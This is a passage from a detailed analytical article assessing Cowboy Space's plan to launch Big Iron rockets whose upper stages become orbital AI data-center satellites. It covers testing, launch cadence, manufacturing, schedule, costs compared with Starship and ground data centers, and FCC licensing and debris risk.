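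Vibration testing has a similar size problem. Engineers normally bolt a satellite to a shaker table that reproduces the vibration of launch, but a 20-tonne stage up to 30 meters long would not fit on most of them. A more practical method is to prove the design by shaking one rack harder than a launch would, and give production racks a milder test. The design test usually exceeds the expected vibration by 3 decibels, or twice the power. The rack also has to withstand steady acceleration. At five times gravity, an 800-kilogram rack loads its mounts as if it weighed 4 tonnes.

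Yaffe's slides report "representative environmental and system level testing of GPUs" at the company's own lab and show computing hardware in a particle-beam test, which imitates radiation in space. They give no vibration levels or failure rates and mention no test of a complete rack. The evidence so far therefore covers components. It is harder to show that thousands of connectors and coolant joints will survive together inside a stage, including while it is transported by road.

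### Chips that wait for a rocket

Chips that are switched off wear very little, because heat and electric current cause most of the wear. Moisture can corrode contacts and stagnant coolant can damage pipes, but dry nitrogen and careful draining prevent most of this damage. A data center waiting to launch loses value mainly because newer chips outperform its own.

Computing per watt in new chips has recently doubled roughly every two years. If that continues, a stage that waits six months falls about 16% further behind the newest hardware, and one that waits eight months, about as long as New Glenn's current grounding is likely to last, falls 21% further behind. Vera Rubin systems date from 2026, so if Cowboy Space kept them for a first flight at the end of 2028, the satellite would start work with two-year-old chips that do about half as much computing per watt as the latest ones.

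The chips in a separate satellite age just as fast, but the satellite's owner may find another rocket sooner. Unlaunched Big Iron stages could also accumulate quickly. SpaceX resumed flights 15 days after a Falcon 9 upper-stage failure in July 2024, which was unusually fast. At 11 launches a day, a pause of that length would leave more than 160 finished satellites on the ground, with about 59,000 GPUs inside.

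### Eleven upper stages a day

The size of a constellation in steady operation depends on how quickly the operator replaces its satellites:

satellites in orbit = launches per year × working life in years

Maintaining the full Stampede constellation would take the 4,000 replacement launches a year calculated earlier, or one every 2 hours and 11 minutes. Filling the constellation at that rate would take five years, and by then the first satellites would be due for replacement. Reaching 20,000 satellites sooner would require a higher rate.

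| New upper stages per year | Comparison | Satellites in orbit with a five-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Agena's average | 65 |
| 165 | Falcon 9 in 2025 | 825 |
| 365 | One a day | 1,825 |
| 4,000 | Full Stampede constellation | 20,000 |

SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9s in 2025, each with a new upper stage. Stampede would need 24 times as many upper stages, and each would be larger and carry a data center. The world made a little over 300 orbital launch attempts that year. Boeing and Airbus together delivered about 1,400 airliners in 2025, so Cowboy Space would have to build nearly three upper stages for every airliner they delivered.

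Satellite makers have come closer to these numbers. SpaceX has built about 70 Starlink satellites a week, or more than 3,600 a year. They are much smaller than Big Iron's satellites, but they show that a factory can build thousands of complex spacecraft a year. SpaceX launches more than 20 at a time, so it has never needed thousands of upper stages to launch them. Longer-lasting satellites would help Cowboy Space as much as a faster factory. If they lasted ten years, the company would need to build only 2,000 a year, although their chips would be very old by the end.

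SpaceX's fastest reuse of a Falcon 9 booster took about nine days. At that pace, 11 launches a day would require about 100 boosters in rotation. If each flew 30 times, Cowboy Space would need about 130 new boosters a year, with nine engines each. Adding one engine for each upper stage brings the total to about 5,200 engines a year, or 14 a day. Most of these would be on upper stages and would not return.

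At this scale, a rocket would fail about every nine days even if 99% of launches succeeded, and Cowboy Space could not stop for months after each failure. It would need either far more reliable rockets than today's or an agreement with regulators about which failures require a pause.

Cowboy Space could still build a smaller Stampede. If it launched Big Iron as often as SpaceX launched Falcon 9 in 2025, it could maintain 825 satellites with a total of 825 megawatts of computing. The company has never launched a rocket, so reaching that rate would be a remarkable achievement.

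### The Kent plant and the solar-cell machinery

Cowboy Space has leased a 291,035-square-foot (27,000-square-meter) building in Kent, south of Seattle. GeekWire reports that it used to be a Costco distribution center and that Newmark, the property broker that arranged the lease, expects the operation to add 300 jobs. The company was advertising 46 positions there. Kent is also home to Blue Origin and Stoke Space, so experienced rocket engineers live nearby, though Cowboy Space will have to compete for them.

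The building still needs work before Cowboy Space can make rockets there. According to Amy Works in *Cowboy Space Leases 291,035 SF Industrial Facility in Kent, Washington*, the planned improvements include new offices, power and ventilation upgrades, and better security.

The floor area gives a rough idea of how many stages the plant could finish. If half of it is for final assembly and a 30-by-5-meter stage takes up 480 square meters, including room to work around it, about 28 stages would fit at once. If each stayed for 30 days, the plant could finish around 340 a year, twice Falcon 9's 2025 output. Cutting the time to ten days, about what Boeing needs for final assembly of a 737, would raise the limit to roughly 1,000.

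At 30 days per stage, a rate of 4,000 a year would put about 330 stages in final assembly at once. They would fill almost six buildings the size of the Kent plant, not counting boosters, engines or solar wings. Labor would be a tighter limit than floor space. Three hundred people working 1,800 hours a year could spend only 135 hours on each of 4,000 stages, less than one month of one person's time. So Kent could be large enough for the first years of production, but the full constellation would need several plants with many more workers or extensive automation.

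According to Yaffe's slides, the company's new machinery can make at least 10 megawatts of solar cells, presumably per year, since solar manufacturers usually quote annual capacity. Ten megawatts would be enough for ten satellites at one megawatt each, but it may supply only about six, because the 6,400-square-meter wings estimated earlier would need cells rated at about 1.7 megawatts to allow for later losses.

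Sustaining Stampede's replacement rate would therefore take between 4 and 7 gigawatts of cells a year, at least 400 times the capacity of the machinery. But some factories for ground panels already each produce more than Stampede would need. If Cowboy Space can use ordinary silicon cells with modest changes for space, getting enough of them should be one of its easier problems. It has signed a research agreement with the US government's renewable energy laboratory on new ways to manufacture the cells.

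### Trailheads

Nexithon Technologies reports that the company plans to launch several times a day from sites it calls Trailheads, each with about four pads. If every pad launched once a day, three Trailheads would be enough for 11 daily launches. SpaceX's three Falcon 9 pads averaged 55 launches each in 2025. At that pace, Stampede would need 73 pads, or about 18 Trailheads.

The dawn-dusk orbit makes frequent launches from one site harder. A rocket has to launch when the Earth's rotation carries its pad beneath the plane of the target orbit, which for a dawn-dusk orbit happens around sunrise and sunset. A site with a safe path only to the south gets one window a day to reach a particular orbit. Cowboy Space could stretch that window to an hour or two by spreading its satellites over slightly different planes, but an hour's delay shifts the plane by 15 degrees and gives the satellite less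 sunlight. Even so, the four pads would have to launch in quick succession, and a pad that could reset in an hour would spend most of the day idle. Putting some satellites into orbit in the opposite direction would allow a second window, but the two groups would then be traveling toward each other.

Propellant supply is another limit. If each rocket holds about 870 tonnes of propellant, as estimated earlier, 11 launches a day would burn some 9,600 tonnes, more than a fifth of it methane. Delivering that much in 20-tonne truckloads would take almost 500 deliveries a day. The sites would need gas pipelines and their own liquid oxygen plants.

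SpaceX's plans show the scale of this undertaking. Aviation Week's *SpaceX Unveils 10-Pad Spaceport In Louisiana For Starship* describes a site with ten launch and landing complexes, where construction would begin next year. Space Daily's *Louisiana built stages of the Saturn V rockets* (2026) puts the full project at $100 billion and 125,000 acres, with a first flight in 2029 and an eventual capacity of thousands of flights a year. Starship is much bigger than Big Iron, so a Trailhead should cost less per pad, but Cowboy Space would need a comparable number of flights.

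Getting permission to launch may take longer than building the launch pads. *SpaceX Is Designing a Launch Pad for a Starship Every 60 Minutes* notes that the Federal Aviation Administration's review of the Texas Starship site covered at most 25 orbital launches a year. Under a similar limit, 4,000 launches a year would require 160 sites. Regulators could allow more flights from remote places, but they have never approved anything close to Stampede's rate.

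### What Cowboy Space has tested

In July 2026 Cowboy Space reached a deal to test its engines at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. It fired a Clydesdale combustion chamber there in October, about a week before the Big Iron event. Yaffe told Woodburn that about 30 people had built and tested the chamber in 90 days, and he described the company as "almost a year ahead of schedule".

Ninety days is fast, and the chamber is a difficult part, where propellant burns at more than 3,000°C. But a complete engine also needs pumps that spin at tens of thousands of revolutions per minute, valves that open in the right order, and a way to start and throttle without damage. Being ahead of schedule has not changed the launch date, which is still the end of 2028, as it was in May.

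The next big test is a firing of the full engine. Yaffe's June slides listed it for summer 2027 as a run through the "mission duty cycle", meaning the engine would burn for as long as it would in flight. Warren Lamont, who leads rocket development and previously worked at Blue Origin, also said in a company video that the first firing should come next year.

Cowboy Space has a satellite, Reason-1, in orbit. It was one of 130 payloads on its Falcon 9, along with a prototype for Google's planned AI data-center constellation, according to Cosmic Log. No results from its power-beaming attempts appear to have become public by early December. In the June slides, the company describes the mission as, to its knowledge, the first demonstration of power beaming from space to the ground. But a Caltech experiment sent a detectable amount of microwave power from space to a rooftop receiver in 2023, though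 Reason-1 would use a laser.

The mission also gives the company practice at running a satellite. It is weaker evidence that Cowboy Space can build a large spacecraft, because another company, Apex, supplied the satellite bus.

The June slides list the launch of Reason-2, the GPU test satellite, for the first half of 2027. If it launches on time and collects data for a year, the results will arrive in mid-2028, when workers should already be building the first Big Iron satellite. If the results showed a serious radiation problem, Cowboy Space would have to either delay the rocket or fly hardware with a known weakness.

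### Whether Big Iron can fly in 2028

Cowboy Space announced its rocket in May 2026 and wants to fly it 31 months later. The table lists four American rockets for comparison. The sums of money cover different things for each rocket, so they show only the rough scale.

| Rocket | Announced | First target | First flight | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 | September 2005 | 2007 | June 2010 | About $300 million for the first version |
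| Vulcan | April 2015 | 2019 | January 2024 | $967 million from a 2018 Air Force award, plus company money |
| New Glenn | September 2016 | By 2020 | January 2025 | More than $2.5 billion, by Blue Origin's 2017 estimate |
| Neutron | March 2021 | 2024 | 2027 at the earliest | About $360 million by the end of 2025 |
| Big Iron | May 2026 | End of 2028 | — | $365 million raised for the whole company by June 2026 |

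Falcon 9 was the quickest of these to fly, at four years and nine months from announcement. If Big Iron took as long, it would fly in early 2031. The four rockets in the table took between about one and a half and nearly three times as long as first planned, and a similar overrun would put Big Iron's first flight between 2030 and 2033. Neither estimate is exact, because work on a rocket usually starts before it is announced.

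Falcon 9 also had a head start, because SpaceX had already flown its Merlin engine on the smaller Falcon 1. Neutron may be the better guide. Like Big Iron, it has nine methane engines, but it has only a little over half of Big Iron's planned thrust. Rocket Lab had years of launch experience when it announced Neutron. A first-stage tank burst in a pressure test in January 2026. By August, a 2026 launch was looking less likely, according to Spaceflight Now's *Window for 2026 launch debut of Rocket Lab’s Neutron rocket ‘is narrowing’* (2026). Two months later, a manufacturing problem pushed the debut into 2027, according to Wall's *Rocket Lab pushes 1st launch of next-gen Neutron rocket to 2027* (2026).

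The time between an engine's first firing and its first flight is harder to shorten. Blue Origin first fired the BE-4, the engine that powers Vulcan and New Glenn, in October 2017, more than six years before it flew. Rocket Lab first fired Neutron's engine in August 2024, at least 29 months before the rocket will launch. Cowboy Space plans to take about 17 months, from a first firing in summer 2027 to a launch in December 2028. In that time it would also have to build at least ten flight engines, qualify both stages and finish a launch pad.

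Money is likely to run short before then. The $365 million has to pay for satellites, lasers, solar cells and computers as well as a rocket. Investors may have to provide sums like those raised by Stoke Space, which has not yet flown its first rocket and is aiming for early 2027. *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets* (Dinner, 2026) reports the company's latest round. Stoke's planned larger version would lift 15 tons to low orbit, while Big Iron is meant to lift more than that to an orbit that is harder to reach.

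Some of Cowboy Space's choices do help. Steel is quicker to work with than carbon fiber, Stennis already has test stands, and the booster doesn't have to land on the first flight. The company could also fly an early upper stage with few computers or none, so the rocket's schedule wouldn't depend on the data center's.

AST SpaceMobile, the other company whose plans Foust doubts, has the same target year. Unlike Cowboy Space, it plans to shorten the work by buying engines and upgrading an existing pad in Virginia. Its chief executive argues that buying engines will skip most of the usual development time. Even so, AST showed only animations and engine videos at the event where it unveiled its rocket.

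The company's executives had acknowledged some of the difficulty before Foust's article appeared. Yaffe told Woodburn, "We just still have a lot of executing to do," and Bhatt cautioned that a lot has to go right, according to Nexithon Technologies. The disclosure attached to the June slides is blunter, calling rocket development "an inherently high-risk endeavor" and warning that delays in engine testing, stage qualification or launch-site work could affect the whole plan.

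It also warns that if the company fails to develop the rocket, it would depend on other launch providers and would therefore have to design a separate satellite for Stampede.

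## What it would cost, compared with reusable rockets and data centers on Earth

Cowboy Space expects its satellites to become cheaper than AI data centers on the ground. On the estimates below, each Big Iron flight, including the new upper stage, would have to cost about $5 million for that to happen. A Falcon 9 upper stage alone costs about twice that. Leaving the stage in orbit can still be cheaper than using a rocket of the same size that recovers its upper stages but flies each one only a few times. The design is much harder to justify against Starship, which should carry about ten times as much.

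### The claim of cost parity

Bhatt has said the design puts the company on a path to matching the cost of data centers on Earth. According to Nexithon Technologies, Cowboy Space has given a date of around 2031 for this, but Nexithon doesn't cite a source, and the date does not appear in Woodburn's report on the October event. Cowboy Space does not appear to have published a cost per satellite, a price per flight or a price for an hour of computing.

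Cowboy Space has mostly explained why it wants its own rocket. Tokenfeed, a digest of press coverage, reports that Bhatt spoke to several launch providers and concluded that no rocket on the market would make computing in orbit cheaper than on Earth. That supports building a different rocket, but it doesn't show that Big Iron would be cheap enough.

A 2031 date would also leave little time for costs to fall. Google's paper on Project Suncatcher assumes that launch prices drop by about 20% each time the total mass launched doubles. If the first Big Iron satellites cost $50 million each without their chips, and that cost fell by 20% each time the number built doubled, it would reach $10 million, roughly the parity level worked out below, at about the 150th satellite. To reach that number by the end of 2031, Cowboy Space would have to launch about 50 a year from the start, whereas Falcon 9 took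 12 years to reach 150 flights.

### What it takes to bring an upper stage back

An upper stage returning from orbit travels three or four times as fast as a returning booster and has to shed roughly ten times as much energy per kilogram. It needs a heat shield, steering fins or flaps, landing gear, and propellant for leaving orbit and landing, all of which take the place of payload.

In its May 2026 cost model, one of the most detailed public ones, Forethought assumes that Starship can carry 180 tonnes if SpaceX recovers only the booster and 150 tonnes if it also recovers the upper stage. Recovering the upper stage therefore reduces the payload by a sixth.

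A smaller rocket would probably lose a larger share of its payload to upper-stage reuse, because a small stage has more surface to protect for its weight. For a rocket of Big Iron's size, with a 6-tonne upper stage, the heat shield, flaps and landing gear might weigh 2.5 tonnes. The stage would also need about 1.7 tonnes of propellant to change its speed by about 220 meters per second to leave an 850-kilometer orbit and perhaps another 400 to land. At the 15.7 kilograms per kilowatt used in the earlier mass budget, the combined 4.2 tonnes would shrink a separate one-megawatt satellite to about 730 kilowatts.

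Rocket companies disagree about whether the penalty is worth accepting. According to Contrary Research, Stoke Space believes that preparing and fitting a second stage for every flight keeps partly reusable rockets like Falcon 9 from getting cheaper. Forethought notes that from 2021 to 2025 Blue Origin looked into reusing New Glenn's upper stage, then shelved the project.

### When leaving the stage in orbit is cheaper

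The two methods can be compared on a rocket of the same size. Wings, radiators and chips cost the same per megawatt in both, so the formulas leave them out:

cost per MW, stage left in orbit = (booster share + operations + new upper stage) ÷ MW launched

cost per MW, stage recovered = (booster share + operations + upper-stage share + refurbishment) ÷ MW launched + extra satellite hardware per MW

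In 2020 Elon Musk put the cost of a Falcon 9 flight with a reused booster at about $15 million. The new upper stage accounted for about $10 million of that, which leaves $5 million for the booster share and operations. Big Iron is larger, but Cowboy Space hopes to build far more of them, so the same figures are a reasonable, fairly generous starting point. At 1.08 megawatts per flight, from the worked mass example, a flight that leaves its stage in orbit costs $13.9 million per megawatt.

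Suppose a recovered stage costs $20 million to build and $1 million to refurbish after each flight, and separate satellites need $1 million of extra frame and steering equipment per megawatt. The cost comparison then depends mostly on how often each stage flies.

| Flights per recovered upper stage | Cost per MW with recovery | Leaving the stage wins if a new one costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $22.9 million | $20 million |
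| 5 | $14.7 million | $11 million |
| 10 | $12.0 million | $8 million |
| 50 | $9.8 million | $5.5 million |

If a stage costs $10 million, Cowboy Space's method is cheaper until a competitor can fly each upper stage about six times. After that, Cowboy Space would have to make its stages cheaper to compete. If Big Iron keeps a heavy steel hull around its computers, which could cut its power to about 870 kilowatts, recovering and reusing the upper stage is cheaper from the fourth flight.

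Giving up recovery of the upper stage is a defensible choice for a company that has never flown a rocket, because a recoverable stage would take longer to develop and early ones might not survive two flights. But the advantage shrinks as other companies get better at reuse, and Cowboy Space would have to keep building a new engine and new tanks for every satellite.

### Starship and SpaceX's 250-kilowatt satellites

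Starship is the competitor most likely to reach those numbers. According to Foust, the ship that SpaceX caught in November had been in flight for 22 and a half hours. The heat shield is exposed to more than 1,400°C during reentry, and the ship came through in good enough condition to fly to the launch tower. But until SpaceX flies the same ship twice, nobody outside the company can tell how much repair a ship needs between flights.

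On Forethought's figures, reusing each ship even once would lower the launch cost per kilogram. Forethought assumes that a booster costs $60 million and a ship $30 million. If only the booster is reused, and it flies ten times, a Starship flight costs $41 million, or $228 per kilogram. If each ship also flew twice, the cost would fall to about $173 per kilogram despite the smaller payload, provided refurbishment stayed within the $5 million per flight that Forethought allows for all operations.

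Dividing dollars per kilogram by watts per kilogram gives dollars per watt, or equivalently, millions of dollars per megawatt. The table shows the results for satellites with 49 watts per kilogram, like the Starlink V2 Mini, and with 100, SpaceX's target.

| Starship, on Forethought's assumptions | Launch cost per kg | Per MW at 49 W/kg | Per MW at 100 W/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rocket every time | $475 | $9.7 million | $4.8 million |
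| Booster flies 10 times, ship once | $228 | $4.7 million | $2.3 million |
| Both fly 10 times | $93 | $1.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Both fly 25 times | $51 | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |

These payload figures are for an orbit that is easier to reach than the dawn-dusk one. If a fully reusable Starship could take only 100 tonnes to the dawn-dusk orbit, its cost per megawatt would rise by half. Even so, launching on Big Iron at $15 million per megawatt would cost more than launching the same capacity on a Starship that SpaceX discarded after one flight. Size explains most of the difference. A $30 million ship that delivers 180 tonnes costs $167 per kilogram of payload, while a $10 million stage that delivers 15 tonnes costs $667.

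At the target of 100 watts per kilogram, each of SpaceX's planned 250-kilowatt Starmind satellites would weigh 2.5 tonnes. Starship could lift sixty of them, or 15 megawatts in total, though they might not all fit inside. The extra frames and steering equipment add some cost, but a failed pump or stuck solar wing would disable only 250 kilowatts, while on Big Iron it could disable a full megawatt.

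Big Iron compares better against the prices SpaceX charges than against SpaceX's own costs, and a competitor such as Cowboy Space would have to pay those prices. Forethought puts today's launch cost at about $1,500 per kilogram. At that rate, launching a megawatt of satellites as light as Starlink's would cost about $31 million, twice as much as a $15 million Big Iron flight. The two would cost the same at about $735 per kilogram. Big Iron could therefore make sense for a company that can't buy cheap Starship flights, even if it costs far more than SpaceX's own method.

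### A megawatt on the ground for five years

On Earth, the same computers need a building, a power supply and cooling. The chips are the largest expense both in orbit and on the ground. Forethought estimates that computing hardware costs $25.6 million per megawatt in either place. Everything else on the ground costs about half as much over five years.

Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) puts the cost of a data center on Earth at about $17 per watt, or $17 million per megawatt, excluding computing hardware. The building will outlast several generations of chips, so only part of that cost applies to any five-year period. The table treats the $17 million as construction cost and spreads it over 20 years at an 8% cost of capital, the return that lenders and investors expect.

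| Ground cost for 1 MW of computing | Five years |
|---|---|
| Building, power equipment and cooling | $8.7 million |
| Electricity for the computers at $60 per megawatt-hour | $2.6 million |
| Electricity for cooling and losses, an extra 20% | $0.5 million |
| Staff, maintenance and taxes (assumed) | $1.5 million |
| **Total without chips** | **$13.3 million** |

Electricity for the computers in a data center on Earth costs about $0.5 million a year, a small part of the total cost, so free sunlight saves an orbital data center little. Most of what the satellite has to replace is concrete, transformers and chillers.

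Forethought's own totals are close to this. Excluding chips, a megawatt costs $12.0 million over five years in a data center connected to the grid and $11.2 million in one with its own solar panels and gas backup. An off-grid site with enough batteries to get through nights and bad weather costs $16.9 million.

### What a Big Iron flight may cost

A satellite has no electricity bill, but its owner pays for nearly everything in advance and writes it off over five years. At the same 8%, each dollar spent before launch costs $1.25 over that time. If ground control and communications cost $0.5 million, everything except the chips can cost at most about $10.2 million per satellite to match the cost of a data center on Earth.

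That budget of about $10 million has to cover the solar wings, radiators, pumps, lasers and power equipment as well as the rocket. Spacecraft builders often pay more than that for the solar arrays alone, but Cowboy Space plans to make its own cells, and ordinary silicon cells are cheap. If mass production brought the cost of everything except the rocket down to $5 million, about $5 million would remain for the flight, which would have to cover a new upper stage, a share of the booster, propellant, the launch crew and the use of the pad.

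If Big Iron's upper stage cost $10 million, as Falcon 9's does, it would use up the entire budget and leave nothing for solar cells. Propellant would cost far less. At the price Forethought uses for Starship, $900,000 for 4,500 tonnes, Big Iron's 870 tonnes would cost about $175,000.

The $5 million also has to cover the cost of developing the rocket. Suppose that cost is $2.5 billion, roughly Blue Origin's early estimate for New Glenn. Spread over 825 satellites, the number Cowboy Space could sustain at Falcon 9's launch rate, it would add $3 million to each. Spread over 20,000, it would add $125,000, so the company needs large numbers of satellites for its finances as well as its factory.

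If a flight costs $15 million and the equipment $5 million, the satellite without chips costs $20 million, about twice the parity level. Because the chips are expensive, the excess over parity adds only about 27% to the total cost of computing. With 360 GPUs running continuously, Cowboy Space would have to charge about 80 cents more per GPU-hour than a data center on the ground with costs of about $2.90 per GPU-hour.

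If Nvidia's chips for orbit cost 10% more than the ground version, the extra $2.6 million would use up about a quarter of the $10.2 million budget.

### Lifetime, failures and earlier power

The parity figure assumes that nothing fails for five years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Budget per satellite without chips | Left for the flight after $5 million of equipment |
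|---|---|---|
| Base case | $10.2 million | $5.2 million |
| Satellite lasts four years | $4.1 million | Nothing |
| Chips stay useful for seven years, in orbit and on the ground | $13.3 million | $8.3 million |
| 5% of launches fail | $8.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Chips fail, and only the satellite hardware around them is wasted | $7.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Chips fail, and the value of the chips is lost too | $3.0 million | Nothing |
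| Alternative is a battery-backed site off the grid | $13.1 million | $8.1 million |

A short life is expensive because the chips are lost when the satellite fails. On the ground, the operator can usually keep its computers when something in the building fails. If a Big Iron satellite lasted only three years, while chips on the ground earned money for five, it could not match the cost of a data center on the ground even if the rocket and satellite were free.

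Launch failures would also be expensive, because each one would destroy about $26 million of chips along with the rocket. Each percentage point added to the failure rate therefore lowers the budget by about $360,000. Operators could insure the chips, but the premium would have to cover the same losses. A Starship failure could also destroy far more value in chips than the price of the launch, since sixty Starmind satellites would carry about $380 million of chips on a flight that might cost SpaceX $14 million.

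Chip failures may be the least certain item. Forethought assumes that a satellite loses 9% of its computing each year to dead chips, radiation and mechanical faults. At that rate, it loses about a fifth of the computing it could have done over its life. To make up for this, its operator has to launch about 38% more satellite hardware over five years, since the wings and radiators that served a dead chip sit unused. The model doesn't count the dead chips themselves as an extra cost of orbit, because chips die on the ground as well. If ground operators get free replacements under warranty and satellite operators don't, the loss is much larger.

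Together, a 5% launch failure rate and the milder case of chip failures reduce the budget to about $6.1 million, which leaves $1.1 million for the flight.

Getting power sooner is the main thing that could raise the budget. IVP, one of Cowboy Space's investors, argues that buying computing hardware and getting it running can take five to eight years, and that companies pay large premiums to shorten the wait. When electricity is scarce, customers may accept an extra 80 cents per GPU-hour. An operator that gets a megawatt running a year earlier also earns an extra year of income from it.

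But customers who don't want to wait for the grid can generate their own power on the ground instead of going to orbit. By Forethought's figures, even a battery-backed system costs only about $5 million more per megawatt over five years than a grid connection, and solar with gas backup costs slightly less than the grid. If the equipment is available, these alternatives set a rough limit on how much extra customers would pay to get power sooner from orbit. Gas turbines also have waiting lists of several years, which raises that limit for now.

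Putting a data center in orbit also takes time. A data center on Earth that joined a five-year grid queue in late 2026 would be connected in late 2031. Big Iron's first satellite would be in orbit about three years earlier if the rocket flew on schedule, but that lead could disappear if it were as late as most new rockets.

### What the independent studies found

Studies of orbital data centers reach very different conclusions, mainly because their launch-cost assumptions differ. None of those described here covers the cost of Big Iron.

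| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Forethought | Parity at about $100 per kg, possibly within three to five years if Starship stays on track |
| Google, Suncatcher | Launch comparable to a ground data center's power costs at $200 per kg, by the mid-2030s |
| SemiAnalysis | Parity in the late 2030s, though orbit could become viable sooner |
| BCG | 2.5 to 3 times the ground cost today, and unlikely to compete |

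Google's paper makes the narrowest comparison, between launch costs and the cost of power for data centers on Earth. At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like the Starlink V2 Mini would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of a five-year life. US data centers spend $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt on power each year. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, so although it shows that launch costs need not rule out orbital computing, it doesn't show that orbit would be cheaper.

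For Big Iron's 15,000 kilograms, $200 per kilogram works out to $3 million per flight, and Forethought's $100 works out to $1.5 million. Both targets are a little too strict, because part of Big Iron's upper stage also replaces satellite hardware, but they fall within the $1 million to $5 million per flight that the parity calculation allows.

In its most optimistic case, Forethought assumes that launches cost $50 per kilogram and that computing equipment weighs less than half as much as on Earth. An orbital data center would then cost $30.3 billion per gigawatt over five years, including chips, which is 19% less than a grid-connected data center on Earth. In its conservative case, with launches at $250 per kilogram, the orbital data center would cost $48.2 billion per gigawatt, 28% more than the one on Earth. Forethought concludes that Starship is the only rocket on track to make launches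 that cheap, and that orbit probably won't hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030.

Optimists also expect the cost comparison to shift in favor of space. In Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, Starcloud founder Philip Johnston argues that each additional data center gets cheaper in space as factories and rockets improve, but more expensive on Earth as the good sites run out. The consultancy Bain & Company calculates that launch costs per unit of computing could fall by as much as 80% by 2035. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), the SemiAnalysis study in the table, quotes the most optimistic of these forecasts, Musk's prediction that within about five years companies will launch a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing a year.

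The sceptics' best argument is that data centers in orbit start with much higher costs than those on Earth. Futurum Group estimates the cost in orbit at about $75 per watt before computing hardware, more than four times its figure for the ground, with the rocket accounting for most of the difference. BCG (2026), another consultancy, thinks orbital data centers could be technically feasible at scale within five to ten years and still fail to compete on cost. More efficient chips will not close the gap by themselves, because they also make ground data centers cheaper to run.

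Cowboy Space can find its first customers without matching the price of computing on Earth. Data Center Frontier suggests that early demand may come from defense, disaster response and the processing of data from other satellites, where having the computer in orbit is an advantage. These customers might pay well above ground prices, but they are unlikely to use the full capacity of 20,000 satellites.

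## Licensing, collision risk and disposal

Cowboy Space needs a US license before it can operate any Stampede satellites, and regulators will judge them partly on how the company disposes of them. An ordinary upper stage can relight its engine within hours of launch and fall into an empty part of the ocean. Big Iron's would stay 700 to 1,000 kilometers up for five years with coolant and pressurized gas on board, and by then its main engine would probably have no propellant left to bring it down. If disposal worked 99% of the time, a fleet of 20,000 satellites would still leave 200 dead ones in orbit.

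### The application to the FCC

Cowboy Space applied to the FCC on 11 May 2026. The agency accepted the application for filing on 12 June, which means only that it passed an initial review. The company wants the FCC to waive seven rules. The table gives the company's reasons as New Space Economy (2026) reports them.

| Rules | Usual requirement | Cowboy Space's reason for a waiver |
|---|---|---|
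| 25.155(b), 25.157(c) | The FCC considers rival requests for the same frequencies together | Stampede needs too little radio spectrum to shut others out |
| 25.164(b), 25.165 | Half the constellation in orbit within six years and all of it within nine, backed by a bond | The rule exists to stop companies from hoarding spectrum |
| 2.106(a), 25.202(g)(1) | Control signals stay in set parts of the spectrum | The satellites need freedom to pick narrow channels |
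| 25.114(a)(1) | Applicants give technical details on a standard form | The form doesn't fit this kind of system |

The waiver of the deployment deadlines matters most. If the FCC granted a license in early 2027, the usual rule would require 10,000 satellites by early 2033. Starting at the end of 2028, Cowboy Space would need about 2,500 launches a year, 15 times the number of Falcon 9 launches SpaceX made in 2025. The company wants to expand with demand "rather than artificially forcing deployment based on a regulatory mandate," Via Satellite reported. But without deadlines, it could hold permission for 20,000 satellites for years while flying only a few.

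Cowboy Space applied before it had finished the design, and the application form describes only four representative satellites, in orbits between 830 and 860 kilometers. On 28 August the FCC wrote to ask for missing details, including the satellites' size, according to SatNews' *The FCC Asked Cowboy Space How Big Its Satellites Are* (2026). Cowboy Space gave the dimensions at its public event two months later, but it is not clear from public reporting whether it has also answered the letter formally. Nexithon Technologies still listed an FCC waiver among Cowboy Space's needs on 29 October, and the agency does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

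The FCC has shown it will license orbital data centers in very large numbers. In November it approved SpaceX's Starmind, a constellation of up to a million satellites, each 70 to 75 meters long (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). The first are to deploy by 2033, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026). But SpaceX already runs more than 10,000 satellites, while Cowboy Space has only just launched its first.

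The approval also makes Stampede's orbits more crowded. Cowboy Space told the FCC it picked its altitudes partly to reduce overlap with other large sun-synchronous constellations, but Starmind's permitted range of 500 to 1,002 kilometers covers all of Stampede's altitudes.

### Objections and replies

The Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works to keep space usable, objected on 10 July. Its *SWF Filing* (2026) points out that low orbit holds about 16,000 active satellites, so Stampede alone would more than double the number. It also quotes Cowboy Space's promise to "assess and limit" the chance of creating debris and replies that the rules call for numbers.

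The foundation asked the FCC to deny or defer every waiver until the company supplies enough detail to judge the risks at full scale. It also proposed a phased license, with expansion depending on how the first satellites perform. Cowboy Space says it can start selling computing with one satellite, so a phased license need not delay its business. But it would make the later satellites less certain, which could matter to investors paying for a factory and a rocket.

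Cowboy Space has formally answered its critics in a "consolidated opposition", and the campaign group CSE has responded. That response is listed alongside CSE's *FAA NPRM Waiver of Environmental Rules at Launch Sites* (2026). In June, Yaffe had given safety one line in his slides, describing the satellites as "designed to comply" with FCC rules and good practice.

When competitors objected to its own data centers, SpaceX (2026) called the sustainability risks they raised "exaggerated" and noted that the FCC had repeatedly rejected such arguments. An environmental and scientific coalition wants the agency to stop granting licenses for orbital data centers until it has reviewed their combined effects, according to Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*. The Starmind approval suggests that the FCC is not inclined to wait for such a review.

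The foundation's best argument is that a risk acceptable for one satellite may not be acceptable when 20,000 satellites each carry it. The FCC's debris rules, which the agency overhauled in *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2020), mostly set limits for one satellite at a time.

| Limit or goal for one satellite | Total for 20,000 satellites |
|---|---|
| 99% chance of successful disposal | 200 dead satellites |
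| At most a 1% chance that small debris prevents disposal | Up to 200 disabled satellites |
| Less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a large object | Up to 20 collisions |
| At most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a casualty on the ground | Up to 2 casualties |

These totals are the most the limits would allow, not forecasts, and the first two rows overlap. But the totals apply to each generation of satellites, so with a five-year life the count restarts every five years.

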